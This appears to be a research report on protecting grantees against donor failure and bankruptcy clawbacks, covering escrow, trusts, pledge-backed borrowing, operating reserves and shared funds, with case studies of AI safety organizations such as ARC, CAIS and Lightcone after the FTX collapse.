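Nonprofits are supposed to reduce the recorded value of pledges they doubt they can collect, but this doesn't help if nobody expects the donor to fail. They must also disclose what they have available for the coming year's expenses, and that figure can include pledges due within the year. A board that wants to know how long its money will last should count only cash and safe investments, after subtracting money it may have to return.

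### Money set aside on the funder's books

A funder that tells a grantee it has "reserved" money for a grant may only have labeled part of its own account. In that case the money still belongs to the funder, and the funder's creditors can take it. The funder could strengthen the promise with a security interest, which gives the grantee a legal right to be paid from that account before other creditors, but the funder's bankruptcy estate can challenge this too if the funder was insolvent.

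A set-aside on the books is more useful at a foundation or another entity that is legally separate from the donor and has few debts. The main danger there is that the entity promises more than its assets will be worth. A fully funded commitment avoids this, provided the entity's safe assets cover both the new grant and its earlier unpaid promises.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million in Treasury bills, $40 million in one company's shares and $6 million in unpaid promises. Under this rule, it can promise another $4 million. If it counted the shares at full value, it could promise another $44 million. If the shares then fell by 90%, the foundation would have $14 million left. That would cover all $10 million of its promises under the rule, but only 28% of the $50 million it could have promised if it had counted the shares.

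The drawback is that the foundation makes fewer grants at first, and if the shares double, it will have been too cautious. It can reduce this problem by selling shares steadily and promising more money as it sells them.

The formal set-aside that can count toward a private foundation's yearly minimum payout protects the grantee much less. The foundation must normally apply to the IRS by the end of the tax year, name a specific project and pay the money within five years. Until it pays, it only has to record the amount in its books as an obligation. It doesn't have to open a separate account or sell any shares, so it could have an approved set-aside for a grant and still be unable to pay it after a crash.

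### How a grant escrow would work

In an escrow, a third party called the agent, usually a bank or trust company, holds the money. The agent signs an agreement with the donor and the grantee that sets out when it will release the money. Escrow is most familiar from property purchases, such as Lightcone Infrastructure's. In the example, the donor would pay the grantee $1 million on the first day and deposit the other $2 million with the agent, which would release $1 million at month 12 and $1 million at month 24.

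The release conditions should be facts the agent can easily check, such as the date and a signed statement that the grantee is still operating and has submitted its yearly report. If the agent needs the donor's approval for each payment, a bankrupt donor's estate can refuse to give it. A donor that wants someone to judge the quality of the work could name an independent reviewer in the agreement.

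The agreement also needs a reversion clause, which states where the money goes if the grantee doesn't meet the conditions. If the clause returns the money to the donor, as donors will usually want, and the donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate takes over the right to it. The estate would then gain from the grantee's failure and might argue over every missed deadline. It would have much less reason to dispute the grant if the clause sent the money to another charity.

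The estate's position therefore depends on the rights the donor kept:

- If the donor could cancel the escrow, the estate can probably cancel it and take the money.
- If the donor could get the money back only when a condition failed, the estate normally has to wait and see whether it does.
- If the donor kept no rights, the estate can recover the money only by challenging the original deposit, for example because the donor was insolvent at the time.

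The last kind of escrow, like any completed transfer, becomes safer from clawback as it ages. If the money was stolen, though, escrow may even make it easier for the estate to recover the money, since all of it is still in one account.

Even a well-written escrow may pay late if the donor goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy automatically stops people from taking the donor's property without the court's permission, so a cautious escrow agent might wait for a judge to confirm that the money isn't the donor's. The grantee therefore still needs a few months of reserves.

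As with an advance, the agent should hold only cash or, for large sums, government debt that matures by the time each payment is due. The donor's own shares are as risky in escrow as in a grantee's account. Long-term government bonds are also too risky. A 20-year bond paying 4% loses about 23% of its value if interest rates rise to 6%, while a one-year bill loses about 2% and still pays in full at the end of the year.

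Escrow costs about as much as an advance payment, plus the agent's fees. The donor also usually can't take a tax deduction until the agent releases the money, unless there is almost no chance of it returning to the donor.

In return, the donor can stop paying a grantee that doesn't do the work. Escrow also protects the money better if the grantee fails. When a charity goes bankrupt, its assets generally go to its creditors, although courts try to preserve some restricted gifts, as Brody explains. Money still in escrow normally doesn't belong to the grantee yet, so the grantee's creditors have a weaker claim to it.

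### A trust for one grantee

A donor can go further and give the $2 million to a trustee, with irrevocable instructions to pay the named grantee $1 million at month 12 and $1 million at month 24. The grantee can sue the trustee for not paying. If the donor was honest and solvent on the day of the gift, the donor's later bankruptcy doesn't affect the payments.

The trust should name another charity to receive the money if the grantee closes or loses its charitable status. Otherwise a court may have to decide who gets the money, or it may return to the donor's estate.

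US tax law gives a trust that benefits only charities much the same restrictions and paperwork as a private foundation, so a separate trust for every $3 million grant is impractical for most donors. An independent foundation that makes only fully funded commitments can protect many grantees against the same risks, although each grantee has a weaker claim to particular money than it would with its own trust.

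### Borrowing against binding pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity, turns governments' pledges into cash years before the governments pay. It sells bonds to investors and gives the proceeds to Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries. As the governments pay their pledges, IFFIm uses the money to repay the bonds.

Eleven governments have made legally binding pledges to IFFIm worth about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). IFFIm's bonds have raised $11.3 billion since 2006, but some of that money repaid earlier bonds. Gavi's programs have received $6.6 billion from IFFIm, according to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026).

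IFFIm has borrowed cheaply. By the end of 2025, its bonds had cost an average of 0.36 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate, compared with 0.26 for its donors' own borrowing, according to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. The governments could therefore have borrowed the money slightly more cheaply themselves and paid Gavi in advance, but IFFIm lets them spread the payments over as many as 20 years of budgets.

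Two rules protect IFFIm's bondholders. The first limits IFFIm's borrowing to a share of the present value of its unpaid pledges. At the end of 2025 the limit was 76.2%, and IFFIm had borrowed about 60%. At the same limit, $2 million of pledges from similar governments would support about $1.5 million of borrowing. The second rule requires IFFIm to hold enough liquid assets to cover the next 12 months of bond payments. Those payments then came to $1.1 billion, and IFFIm held $1.5 billion.

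These terms are possible only because the donors have high credit ratings. Britain accounts for 46% of the pledges, and Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026) rates IFFIm AA-, the same as Britain. France was also rated AA- in Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2025), but by June 2026 it had dropped to A+. IFFIm kept its rating because donors rated AA- or better still owed it $2.6 billion, twice its net debt of $1.3 billion. A British downgrade would be more serious, since the donors rated above Britain owe only about $1.1 billion, which is less than the net debt.

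Even these pledges aren't certain to arrive in full and on time. Fitch Ratings notes that one government paid several months late in 2019, and that Spain's cabinet must approve the country's payments every year. No government has to cover another's missed payment. The governments can also pay less if countries on a list of those Gavi helps fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. If Bangladesh did, they could cut their payments by 5%. No country on the list has been that far behind since 2021.

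If a government defaulted on its pledge, Gavi would keep the money it had already received, and IFFIm's reserves and then its investors would take the loss. But IFFIm can delay new payments to Gavi if it needs the money to pay its debts. It also can't keep borrowing against the same pledges, so it needs new ones. Six governments have recently promised it around $800 million more.

IFFIm's accounts also show how pledges distort a charity's results. British rules require it to record each pledge in full at the start, so it reported a surplus of $1.18 billion in 2020 and has reported a deficit every year since, including $353 million in 2025. The deficits arise mostly because it is passing on money it recorded as income years ago.

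A grantee that borrows against pledges in its own name takes on the risk that donors will not pay, which IFFIm's investors bear for Gavi. Combined Jewish Philanthropies had borrowed from banks against its donors' pledges, and it would still have owed the banks if the judge had rejected its claim against Morton Shoe.

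## How large a reserve does a grantee need, and can funders share the risk?

Advance payments, independent entities and escrow all need the donor's cooperation, but a grantee can build an operating reserve by itself. The reserve helps whether the donor becomes poorer, goes bankrupt or turns out to be a thief. But a sufficient reserve can take years to save, so the grantee may also need help from other funders.

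### Measuring runway

A grantee's runway is its unrestricted liquid assets divided by its monthly spending. Liquid assets are cash and anything the grantee can quickly sell for a predictable price.

Suppose a research group spends $100,000 a month and has net assets of $3 million. It owns a building worth $1.2 million, a donor has pledged $800,000 but not yet paid it, and $600,000 of its cash is restricted to one project. Only the remaining $400,000 is free to use. That would cover four months of spending, whereas dividing all its net assets by its monthly spending would suggest 30 months.

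A building can take months to sell, and the group may need it to work in. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, ran short of cash while it owned valuable property. An unpaid pledge may become worthless when the donor collapses, just when the group would need it most. The group has the project money, but using it for other salaries would break the terms of the grant. *Net Operating Reserves*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, likewise excludes restricted funds and endowments from a reserve.

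The formula can be a little too pessimistic about project grants. If the project accounts for half of the group's spending, the project's $600,000 covers that half for a year, and the free $400,000 covers the other half for eight months.

### Setting a target

The size of the reserve depends on how much income the grantee could lose and how long it would take to replace:

**Reserve = monthly spending × share of income at risk × months to replace it or close down in order**

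If the research group gets 60% of its income from one donor and would need nine months to replace that money, the group needs a reserve of $100,000 × 0.6 × 9, or $540,000. It could spend six months looking for a new funder and, if it failed, use the last three to give staff notice and end its lease.

The share of income at risk should include every donor who could fail for the same reason. If another 20% of the group's income comes from a donor who owns the same company's stock, the reserve target rises to $720,000. The grantee in the $3 million example has only one donor, so a nine-month reserve would take $750,000, a quarter of the grant.

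The number of months is the hardest part to estimate. A grantee may know how long it usually takes to find a funder, but after a large donor fails, many grantees are looking at once. Many were also looking at once when American governments cut grants in 2025. George Mason University's *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts Study* found that even nonprofits without government funding had more trouble raising money.

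Nonprofits commonly aim to keep three months of expenses in reserve. Irvin and Furneaux (2021), in *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, measured how much revenue varied in 25 types of nonprofit and calculated a reserve target for each. Some types needed as much as a year of expenses.

The Future of Life Institute depends almost entirely on the Lightcone Foundation, and by the formula it looks badly exposed. At its 2025 rate of spending, it would have needed about $34 million to cover nine months, or $14 million if it stopped making grants to others, but it had only $4.3 million. The institute can rely on sharing board members with its main donor, which few grantees can do.

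### Do reserves help grantees survive?

The evidence is thin. In *Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19*, Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah (2024) matched surveys of nonprofits in Nebraska and Iowa with their tax data. The analysis that included reserves covered 63 organizations in October 2020 and sorted them into five reserve levels, from none to more than a year.

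Nonprofits with reserves about one level higher, such as four to six months instead of one to three, were 13 points less likely to report budget adjustments, although the statistical evidence was weak. Reserves had no significant link to cuts in services. That isn't very surprising, since even a theater with plenty of money had to close during a lockdown. The sample was small, and the study measured how nonprofits responded, not whether they survived.

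The pandemic was a poor test of survival. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Most Nonprofits Emerging From Pandemic Wounded but Still Operating* found little sign of widespread failures a year later, though Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, had expected thousands to close. Government aid probably helped a lot, since 81% of the organizations in Hoang and colleagues' October analysis received some. A grantee whose private donor collapses can't expect such aid.

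The 2025 cuts are a closer comparison because they took away a funder. About a third of the 2,737 American nonprofits in a representative survey had their government funding disrupted in the first half of that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (2025). Of those, 29% cut staff within four to six months, compared with 15% of all nonprofits, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown*. Those figures imply a rate of about 8% among nonprofits without a disruption. Nonprofits evidently cut jobs soon after losing a funder, but the comparison doesn't show how many of those jobs a larger reserve would have saved.

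The case for reserves therefore rests mainly on arithmetic. A group that loses $60,000 a month and has $540,000 in reserve can keep paying its staff for nine months.

### Why grantees hold too little

In early 2025, the Nonprofit Finance Fund surveyed 2,206 nonprofits and found that 52% had enough cash for three months or less, and 18% for one month or less, according to The NonProfit Times' *Survey*. Calabrese's *Running on Empty* found that size did little to predict a nonprofit's reserves, but that those relying heavily on a few public funders tended to have less.

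Some grantees worry that savings will count against them. A funder choosing between two equally good applicants may reasonably fund the one that would otherwise close. In Hoang and colleagues' study, nonprofits with larger reserves were less likely to receive government aid, though they may have had less need to apply.

A grantee can reduce this problem with a written policy that states the size of the reserve, when the board may use it and how the grantee will refill it. Funders can also reward saving. *It's Time to End Nonprofits' Hand-to-Mouth Way of Life*, an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that funders should require applicants to have at least three months of reserves. That requirement would shut out many new groups unless someone first helped them save.

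Restricted grants are a more basic obstacle, since a grantee usually can't save money that it must spend on a project. Even if the research group could save 5% of its $1.2 million yearly budget, it would need nine years to reach $540,000. A funder that wants its grantees to have reserves will often have to pay for them. The Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* describes a program for 37 grantees, 20 of which had no reserve. Some had to raise as much as $125,000 on top of their usual fundraising. That amount would cover only about six weeks of expenses for a group with a $1 million yearly budget.

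In AI safety, people who expect very advanced AI within a few years have another reason not to save, because they think work done now is worth much more than work done later. But if the next few years matter most, a team that breaks up during them is also a greater loss.

As a rough calculation, suppose the group thinks work in three years will be worth half as much as work today. By keeping $540,000 until then, it gives up the equivalent of 2.7 months of present work. If losing its donor without a reserve would set the group back a year of work, the reserve is worthwhile when the chance of losing the donor in those three years is above about 23%. If work in three years is worth only a fifth less than work today, the threshold is 9%. A group with short timelines and a very stable donor might therefore sensibly hold less, but one that depends on a single volatile fortune probably shouldn't.

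### A separate reserve for clawbacks

If a donor goes bankrupt, a grantee should move any unspent money from that donor into a second reserve, held in a separate account, and stop counting it as runway. If $150,000 of the research group's $400,000 came from the bankrupt donor, the group's runway falls from four months to two and a half.

A grantee can usually release its reserve once the estate's deadline to sue has passed, though Molly recommended that FTX grantees first ask a lawyer about their own situation.

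This kind of reserve makes less sense while a donor is still solvent, because a grantee that held every payment until the lookback period had passed would get little work done. The reserve becomes reasonable when the grantee has a specific reason to doubt the donor.

Clawbacks of money the grantee has already spent are harder to plan for because they fall so unevenly. Most of the nonprofits that FTX's lawyers contacted had repaid nothing by early 2024, while Effective Ventures had repaid everything it received in 2022. A grantee that set aside a third of its grant would probably have saved far too much or far too little. When only a few grantees lose a lot, sharing the risk is usually cheaper than having each one hold its own reserve.

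### Open Philanthropy's emergency call

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from Future Fund grantees on 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Grantees had to work in one of the areas it funded to protect humanity's long-term future: AI risk, biosecurity, or building the community of people who work on such problems. They could apply if they had not received all their money, or if they wanted to set aside what they had received to return to creditors. Others could apply if the collapse had affected their funding indirectly, for example because they had expected a grant from a Future Fund grantee.

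The staff also encouraged grantees with plenty of runway to apply. They kept the form short and told applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. They handled urgent cases first. Other applicants could expect an answer within six weeks, or later if it was unclear whether they met the new standard.

Open Philanthropy did not guarantee funding to anyone. It judged each application roughly as it would any other, while giving some weight to stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It was also raising its standard for all longtermist grants. In November it paused most new commitments in those areas, partly because FTX's former grantees needed money and partly because its own assets had fallen. It continued to honor its existing commitments.

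To set the new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* reported that 40% of its own past grants by dollar value would clearly qualify, and another 30% would qualify under some conditions.

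A project that could easily have won a grant in 2021 might therefore have failed to get one a year later. The new standard also applied to organizations that had never taken FTX money, and Open Philanthropy expected to end support for more grantees than usual. Its emergency help shifted part of FTX's losses onto these grantees, although it tried to give them time to plan.

According to Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, who had just started making grants for technical AI safety research, worked full time on applications from FTX's grantees until about late January 2023. The Cambridge student whose college had given him until 31 January to find a funder had very little room for delay.

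The program's overall total doesn't seem to be public. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals who needed help changing careers, but lists its grants to organizations separately. One of those was $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalize to data they weren't trained on.

Open Philanthropy said that other donors considering gifts of $100,000 or more could add to its effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 per grantee through a form that took under ten minutes. The money came from its staff and other donors, not from FTX. A grant of that size could cover a student's rent for several months, but it would fund the $100,000-a-month research group for at most three days.

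### Can anyone insure a grantee against clawback?

Some grantees had FTX money in the bank but were almost destitute because they were afraid to spend it. *Insurance against FTX clawbacks*, a forum post from November 2022, proposed insuring their grants. A grantee with $20,000 from FTX would pay an insurer $5,000 and feel free to spend the other $15,000. If the estate recovered the grant, the insurer would pay the full $20,000. The insurer would break even if the chance of recovery was 25%.

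Guaranteeing grantees against clawback could cost a funder much less than replacing frozen grants. Replacing $20 million of grants costs $20 million, but guaranteeing them costs $5 million on average if the chance of clawback is 25%. A reader of Open Philanthropy's call asked whether it would offer such guarantees, and its staff replied that they didn't expect to.

One drawback of insurance is that it makes lawsuits more likely. Another reader gave the example of a careless philosophy student who breaks your leg. Suing is pointless if the student has no money, but if the student is insured, you are much more likely to sue and less likely to settle for a small sum. The people running a bankruptcy estate would probably reason the same way, and might ignore 50 penniless researchers until they learned that a rich foundation would pay for them all. The policy would be hard to keep secret, since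 US federal courts generally require defendants to disclose insurance that could cover a judgment.

A fund that pays only for lawyers would avoid much of this problem, because it would help grantees resist weak claims without increasing what the estate could collect from them.

One commenter also objected on moral grounds, arguing that grantees with unspent FTX money were holding stolen property and should try to return it, not buy insurance so they could spend it. The commenter had more sympathy for grantees who had already spent the money. A supporter of insurance answered that nobody yet knew how much of FTX's money was stolen, and that FTX's customers would benefit if an insurer made sure there was money to repay them.

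This reply is convincing only if the insurer pays whenever money is owed. Many grantees might feel obliged to return money even if no court ordered it, and an insurer can't easily price that risk. One suggestion was for the insurer to match whatever the grantee returned from its own funds, so that the grantee would share the cost.

Clawbacks also tend to happen at the same time. If a court rules against one FTX grantee, the estate can use the same argument against others, and an insurer covering hundreds of grantees could go bankrupt.

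A grantee might instead want insurance against a donor's failure to pay. In *Is there an insurance product that covers clawbacks?*, one contributor thought the closest existing products were trade credit insurance, which pays a seller whose customer defaults, and credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. But the contributor doubted that an insurer would cover one grantee against one donor for a few million dollars, because investigating the donor would cost too much. Grantees of the same donor could buy a policy together and share that cost.

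### When a shared fund works

Grantees could also share a reserve. Suppose ten research groups each need $540,000 and each depend on a different donor, with every donor having an independent 5% chance of failing in any year. Separate reserves would total $5.4 million. A shared fund of $1.08 million could cover any two failures, which would be enough in almost 99% of years.

If all ten groups depend on the same donor, the shared fund saves them almost nothing. They all need it in the same 5% of years, and $1.08 million then gives each group $108,000, less than two months of its lost income. To protect them fully, the fund would need the whole $5.4 million.

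A fund also fails if it owns the same asset as the donor. Suppose it has the full $5.4 million, but in shares of the company that made the donor rich. If the shares fall by 90%, the donor stops paying all ten groups and the fund has $540,000 left, enough for one of them. Relying on a second donor's promise of emergency help is no safer if that donor owns the same stock.

Different assets can lose value at the same time. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had no money in FTX, but technology stocks and cryptocurrencies both fell sharply in 2022, and it lost almost half of its available assets that year. It could still help, but it had less to give when more people needed funding.

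A backstop can also be too small to replace a lost funder. American governments give nonprofits at least $240 billion a year, more than twice what all foundations give, according to Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026). Foundations couldn't have made up for a large cut in that support even if their own investments had done well. An emergency fund for AI safety would be more manageable, but it would have to hold cash or short-term government debt and raise money from people who could still afford to give if AI stocks crashed.

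## Which protections would have helped AI safety organizations in 2022?

When FTX failed, the best protection for an AI safety organization was funding from another source. Advance payments, independent entities and escrow would all have relied on FTX's money, which creditors could try to recover wherever it was. Those three would have worked much better if Sam Bankman-Fried had been honest and had only lost his fortune.

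### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022 and still had most of it when FTX collapsed. ARC decided to return the full $1.25 million because it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, according to its *Funding from FTX* (2022).

ARC didn't return the money immediately. It wasn't yet clear how to do so responsibly, so ARC set the money aside, and said it might change its mind about returning it if the customers unexpectedly got everything back. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

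ARC called returning its FTX grant a particularly straightforward decision because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had already spent their FTX money, especially on projects they wouldn't otherwise have started, and that couldn't easily raise more.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, more than five times ARC's grant.

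FTX's new management wanted to know what had happened to the money. According to its court filing, CAIS refused to provide an accounting voluntarily, and didn't answer a formal request after a phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October failed to settle the matter. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that on 25 October the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena covering the payments and any contracts behind them. CAIS hadn't commented when PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) appeared.

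The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had probably spent little of FTX's money when FTX went bankrupt. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave CAIS a final grant of $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations (*Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, 2023). At that rate, CAIS would have spent less than $1 million in the six months between FTX's first payment and the bankruptcy, though it may have signed contracts for more.

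Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax returns, lists total 2022 revenue of $6.66 million for CAIS. If that includes the FTX payments, nearly all of CAIS's income that year came from FTX. But CAIS found other support. Besides the final grant, Open Philanthropy had funded it in April 2023, and Cause IQ lists a $5.16 million grant from the Good Ventures Foundation.

There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit against CAIS or a settlement with it. The estate's deadline for new suits has passed, so CAIS should be safe from one unless it agreed to extend the deadline. CAIS may have settled privately, or the estate may have dropped the matter. A private settlement seems more likely, since the estate was willing to sue Goodly Labs over about a tenth as much money.

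### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum that publishes a lot of AI safety research, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In 2022 it was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that was the legal recipient of its grants.

The estate first sought records from CFAR to examine whether it had received more than $4 million of the estate's funds (Keely, 2023, *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*). CFAR asked the judge to reject the subpoena, arguing that its donations had come from FTX's charitable arm, which wasn't in bankruptcy (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). In May 2024 the estate sued CFAR, two Lightcone entities and the FTX Foundation itself (PacerMonitor, 2024, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*).

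The FTX estate wanted $4.9 million back. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) lists a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totaling $2.9 million. The money included a $1 million deposit on the former hotel that became Lighthaven. The estate described this deposit as an unrepaid loan and complained that CFAR had ignored its messages for months.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave a different account. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million in grants on the work FTX wanted to support, mainly an office for researchers, LessWrong, and a related forum for alignment research, and had committed the rest in contracts. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter.

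Habryka wrote that he had asked Lightcone's two biggest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing liabilities. Habryka admitted that he hadn't answered some of the estate's messages. Every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, but he later thought this advice was a mistake.

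Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of its available cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without proposing another figure, then sued.

Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the $1 million deposit. An FTX company had paid it to the title company handling the hotel purchase, which was supposed to return it after the sale. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The title company couldn't reach the FTX company at its usual address, and a few weeks later asked Lightcone how to return the money. In mid-2024 Habryka thought the title company probably still had it. It doesn't seem to be public whether the estate ever collected it.

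According to Habryka's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, a little under half of its FTX grants and more than twice its first offer. Legal fees cost it about $600,000, another 15% of the grants.

Tallinn and his fund's parent organization provided the $1.7 million, largely as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expected to withhold half of whatever his fund later recommended for Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million. The fund would therefore have to recommend almost $2.6 million before Lightcone received its grants in full again. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank at that point and expected to spend $3 million over the next year, so its cash would last less than a month.

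### A grantee still waiting for its money

Suppose the Future Fund promised a two-person research group $240,000, close to the fund's average AI grant, for two years of work at $10,000 a month. The group started two months before the collapse, expecting its first payment soon, and spent $20,000 of its founders' savings.

The estate has nothing to reclaim from this group, but the group has lost its whole grant, and the founders have no funding for 22 months of planned work.

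### Testing the protections

In this table, FTX's own money pays for the advance, the entity and the escrow, while other donors pay for the reserve.

| Protection | ARC: paid, mostly unspent | CAIS: paid, probably mostly unspent | Lightcone: paid and spent | Small group: promised, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance payment | No difference, since ARC apparently had its whole grant already | Little help, since more FTX money would have meant a larger claim | Probably harmful, since Lightcone might have spent the extra money too | Helps at first, but the estate could reclaim up to $240,000 |
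| Independent entity | Little help, since the estate could follow the money to ARC | Little help, for the same reason | Helps only if the entity can repay the estate from other money | Little help, since the entity would probably freeze its grants |
| Escrow | Little help, since the money would be frozen with the agent instead | Reduces the possible claim, but doesn't fund any work | Reduces the possible claim, but leaves Lightcone short of cash sooner | Little help, since the agent would probably wait for a judge |
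| Reserve | Helps, because ARC can set the grant aside and keep working | Helps, because CAIS can operate during the dispute | Helps, because Lightcone can settle without giving up future grants | Helps, because $60,000 buys six months to find a new funder |

An advance would have left the small group with $220,000 on the day of the collapse. Freezing the money until the estate's deadline would have meant waiting longer than the rest of the project was due to last. The estate might never have sought repayment from such a small group, but it did sue Goodly over a payment of $185,000. A cautious group could have spent $60,000 of the advance on six months of work while it looked for another funder. That would have been better than having no money, provided the group could survive a demand for repayment.

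A more independent foundation would still have gotten its money from FTX, so it could have protected its grantees only by repaying the estate in full, as Effective Ventures did. Suppose FTX had given a foundation $100 million, and the foundation had already granted $40 million. With no other assets, it could return only $60 million, and the estate could still pursue the grantees for the rest.

Lightcone's deposit is the closest thing to a test of escrow, although it was meant to secure a property purchase rather than a grant. Habryka agreed that the $1 million should go back to FTX, yet it apparently stayed with the title company for over a year and a half. An escrow agent might have taken even longer to release a grant that both the estate and a grantee wanted.

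Escrow can limit what a grantee owes if the donor goes bankrupt, because the estate can't reclaim money from a grantee that never received it. FTX approved a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone in October 2022, about five weeks before the bankruptcy. If an escrow agent had still held that grant, the estate's claim for Lightcone's grants would have been about $2.5 million instead of $4 million. Lightcone would also have had $1.5 million less for its staff and contractors.

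A reserve would have helped in all four positions, but it might not have reduced the amount a grantee repaid. ARC returned its whole grant minus its costs, and BERI returned all its FTX funds. Lightcone, which had little cash, paid less than half. These are only a few cases, and ARC had moral reasons for returning the money, but an estate may well demand more from a grantee that can afford it. If Lightcone had held another $2 million, it might have had to pay more than $1.7 million, but it would at least have had more freedom to decide which work to keep.

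Tallinn's advance worked like an emergency reserve that Lightcone had to refill from its future income. Few grantees had a donor willing to advance them money, and a second donor can also stop giving. By late 2024 Good Ventures had stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone, for reasons unrelated to the FTX settlement. Cash that Lightcone already held wouldn't have depended on either donor's later decisions.

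### If FTX had been honest

Suppose FTX had kept its customers' deposits safe and Bankman-Fried had made his fortune legitimately, but FTX's tokens and everything else he owned had lost 90% of their value in November 2022.

If Sam Bankman-Fried had had no debts, a 90% fall in the value of his assets would have reduced a $22 billion fortune to $2.2 billion. The $90 million that the Future Fund reportedly left unpaid would have been about 4% of what remained. He could have paid every promised grant without any of the four protections, as long as he still wanted to and could sell enough of his assets.

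Debt makes the same fall much more dangerous. With $25 billion of assets and $3 billion of debts, he would also have been worth $22 billion. After the fall he would have had $2.5 billion of assets, $500 million less than he owed. His unpaid grantees would then have competed with his lenders in bankruptcy.

The table shows how the small group would have fared under this second version. It assumes that he was solvent when he funded each arrangement, and that an entity holding FTX tokens had just enough to cover its promises before the collapse.

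| Protection | Under fraud | After an honest 90% fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing, or a small share of the bankruptcy estate if a court accepts the claim |
| Advance payment in cash | $220,000 left, but the estate may reclaim it | $220,000 left, enough to finish the project |
| Independent entity that sold the tokens | Payments probably frozen | $240,000 on schedule, if the entity itself promised the grant |
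| Independent entity that kept the tokens | Payments probably frozen, and the tokens nearly worthless | About $24,000 |
| Escrow in cash | Payments probably frozen | $240,000 as the group meets the conditions, perhaps after a delay |
| Reserve of $60,000 from other donors | Six months of work | Six months of work |

ARC could have kept its $1.25 million and CAIS its $6.5 million. Lightcone would still have lost one of its three largest funders, but it would have had a strong case for keeping its grants and probably wouldn't have needed a $1.7 million settlement. The title company would still have had to return the deposit, because it was never a gift.

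The date of the crash also matters. If it had happened in June 2022, Bankman-Fried would have been insolvent from then on, and anything he gave afterward could have been open to clawback even if he had been honest. Lightcone's $2 million grant from March would have been safe, but the roughly $1.9 million in grants that followed would not. Any payments CAIS received between the crash and September would also have been at risk. Grantees should therefore be more careful with money an indebted donor gives after a crash than with money the same donor gave before it.

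### Verdicts that rest on untested law

It is unclear whether independent entities would have protected grantees, because Lightcone's case ended in a settlement and no judge seems to have publicly ruled on CFAR's argument about the separate charity. The case against Goodly could eventually answer this, but even if the grantee won on that point, it would still be exposed to a claim as a later recipient.

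The settlement also didn't test the weak but possible defense that Lightcone gave FTX value by doing the work FTX had funded. FTX's suits over political donations haven't resolved the question either. In July 2025, the estate agreed to dismiss suits against six political organizations over about $28.75 million (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*).

The claim that an escrow agent would have frozen the money is a guess, because no FTX grantee seems to have had a grant in escrow. The terms of the escrow agreement could also have changed the outcome.

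The conclusion that a grantee can keep an advance from an honest, solvent donor is much more certain. The main dispute would be over whether the donor was solvent, since the quoted price of a thinly traded token can be far above what a large holder could sell it for. In the example, the assets would be worth $12.5 billion at half their quoted value, which would cover $3 billion of debts but not $13 billion.

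The 1998 protection for charitable gifts might not have helped Lightcone even if it had covered gifts from companies and foundations, as Habryka suggested it should. A commenter pointed out that a limit based on profits would have protected nothing, because FTX had reported large tax losses. A shorter lookback period would have protected FTX's transfers to Lightcone only if it were very short, because FTX made them all within about seven months. The commenter was more open to protecting large gifts from companies that had passed a full audit.

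## How firm are the promises of donors who hold AI company stock?

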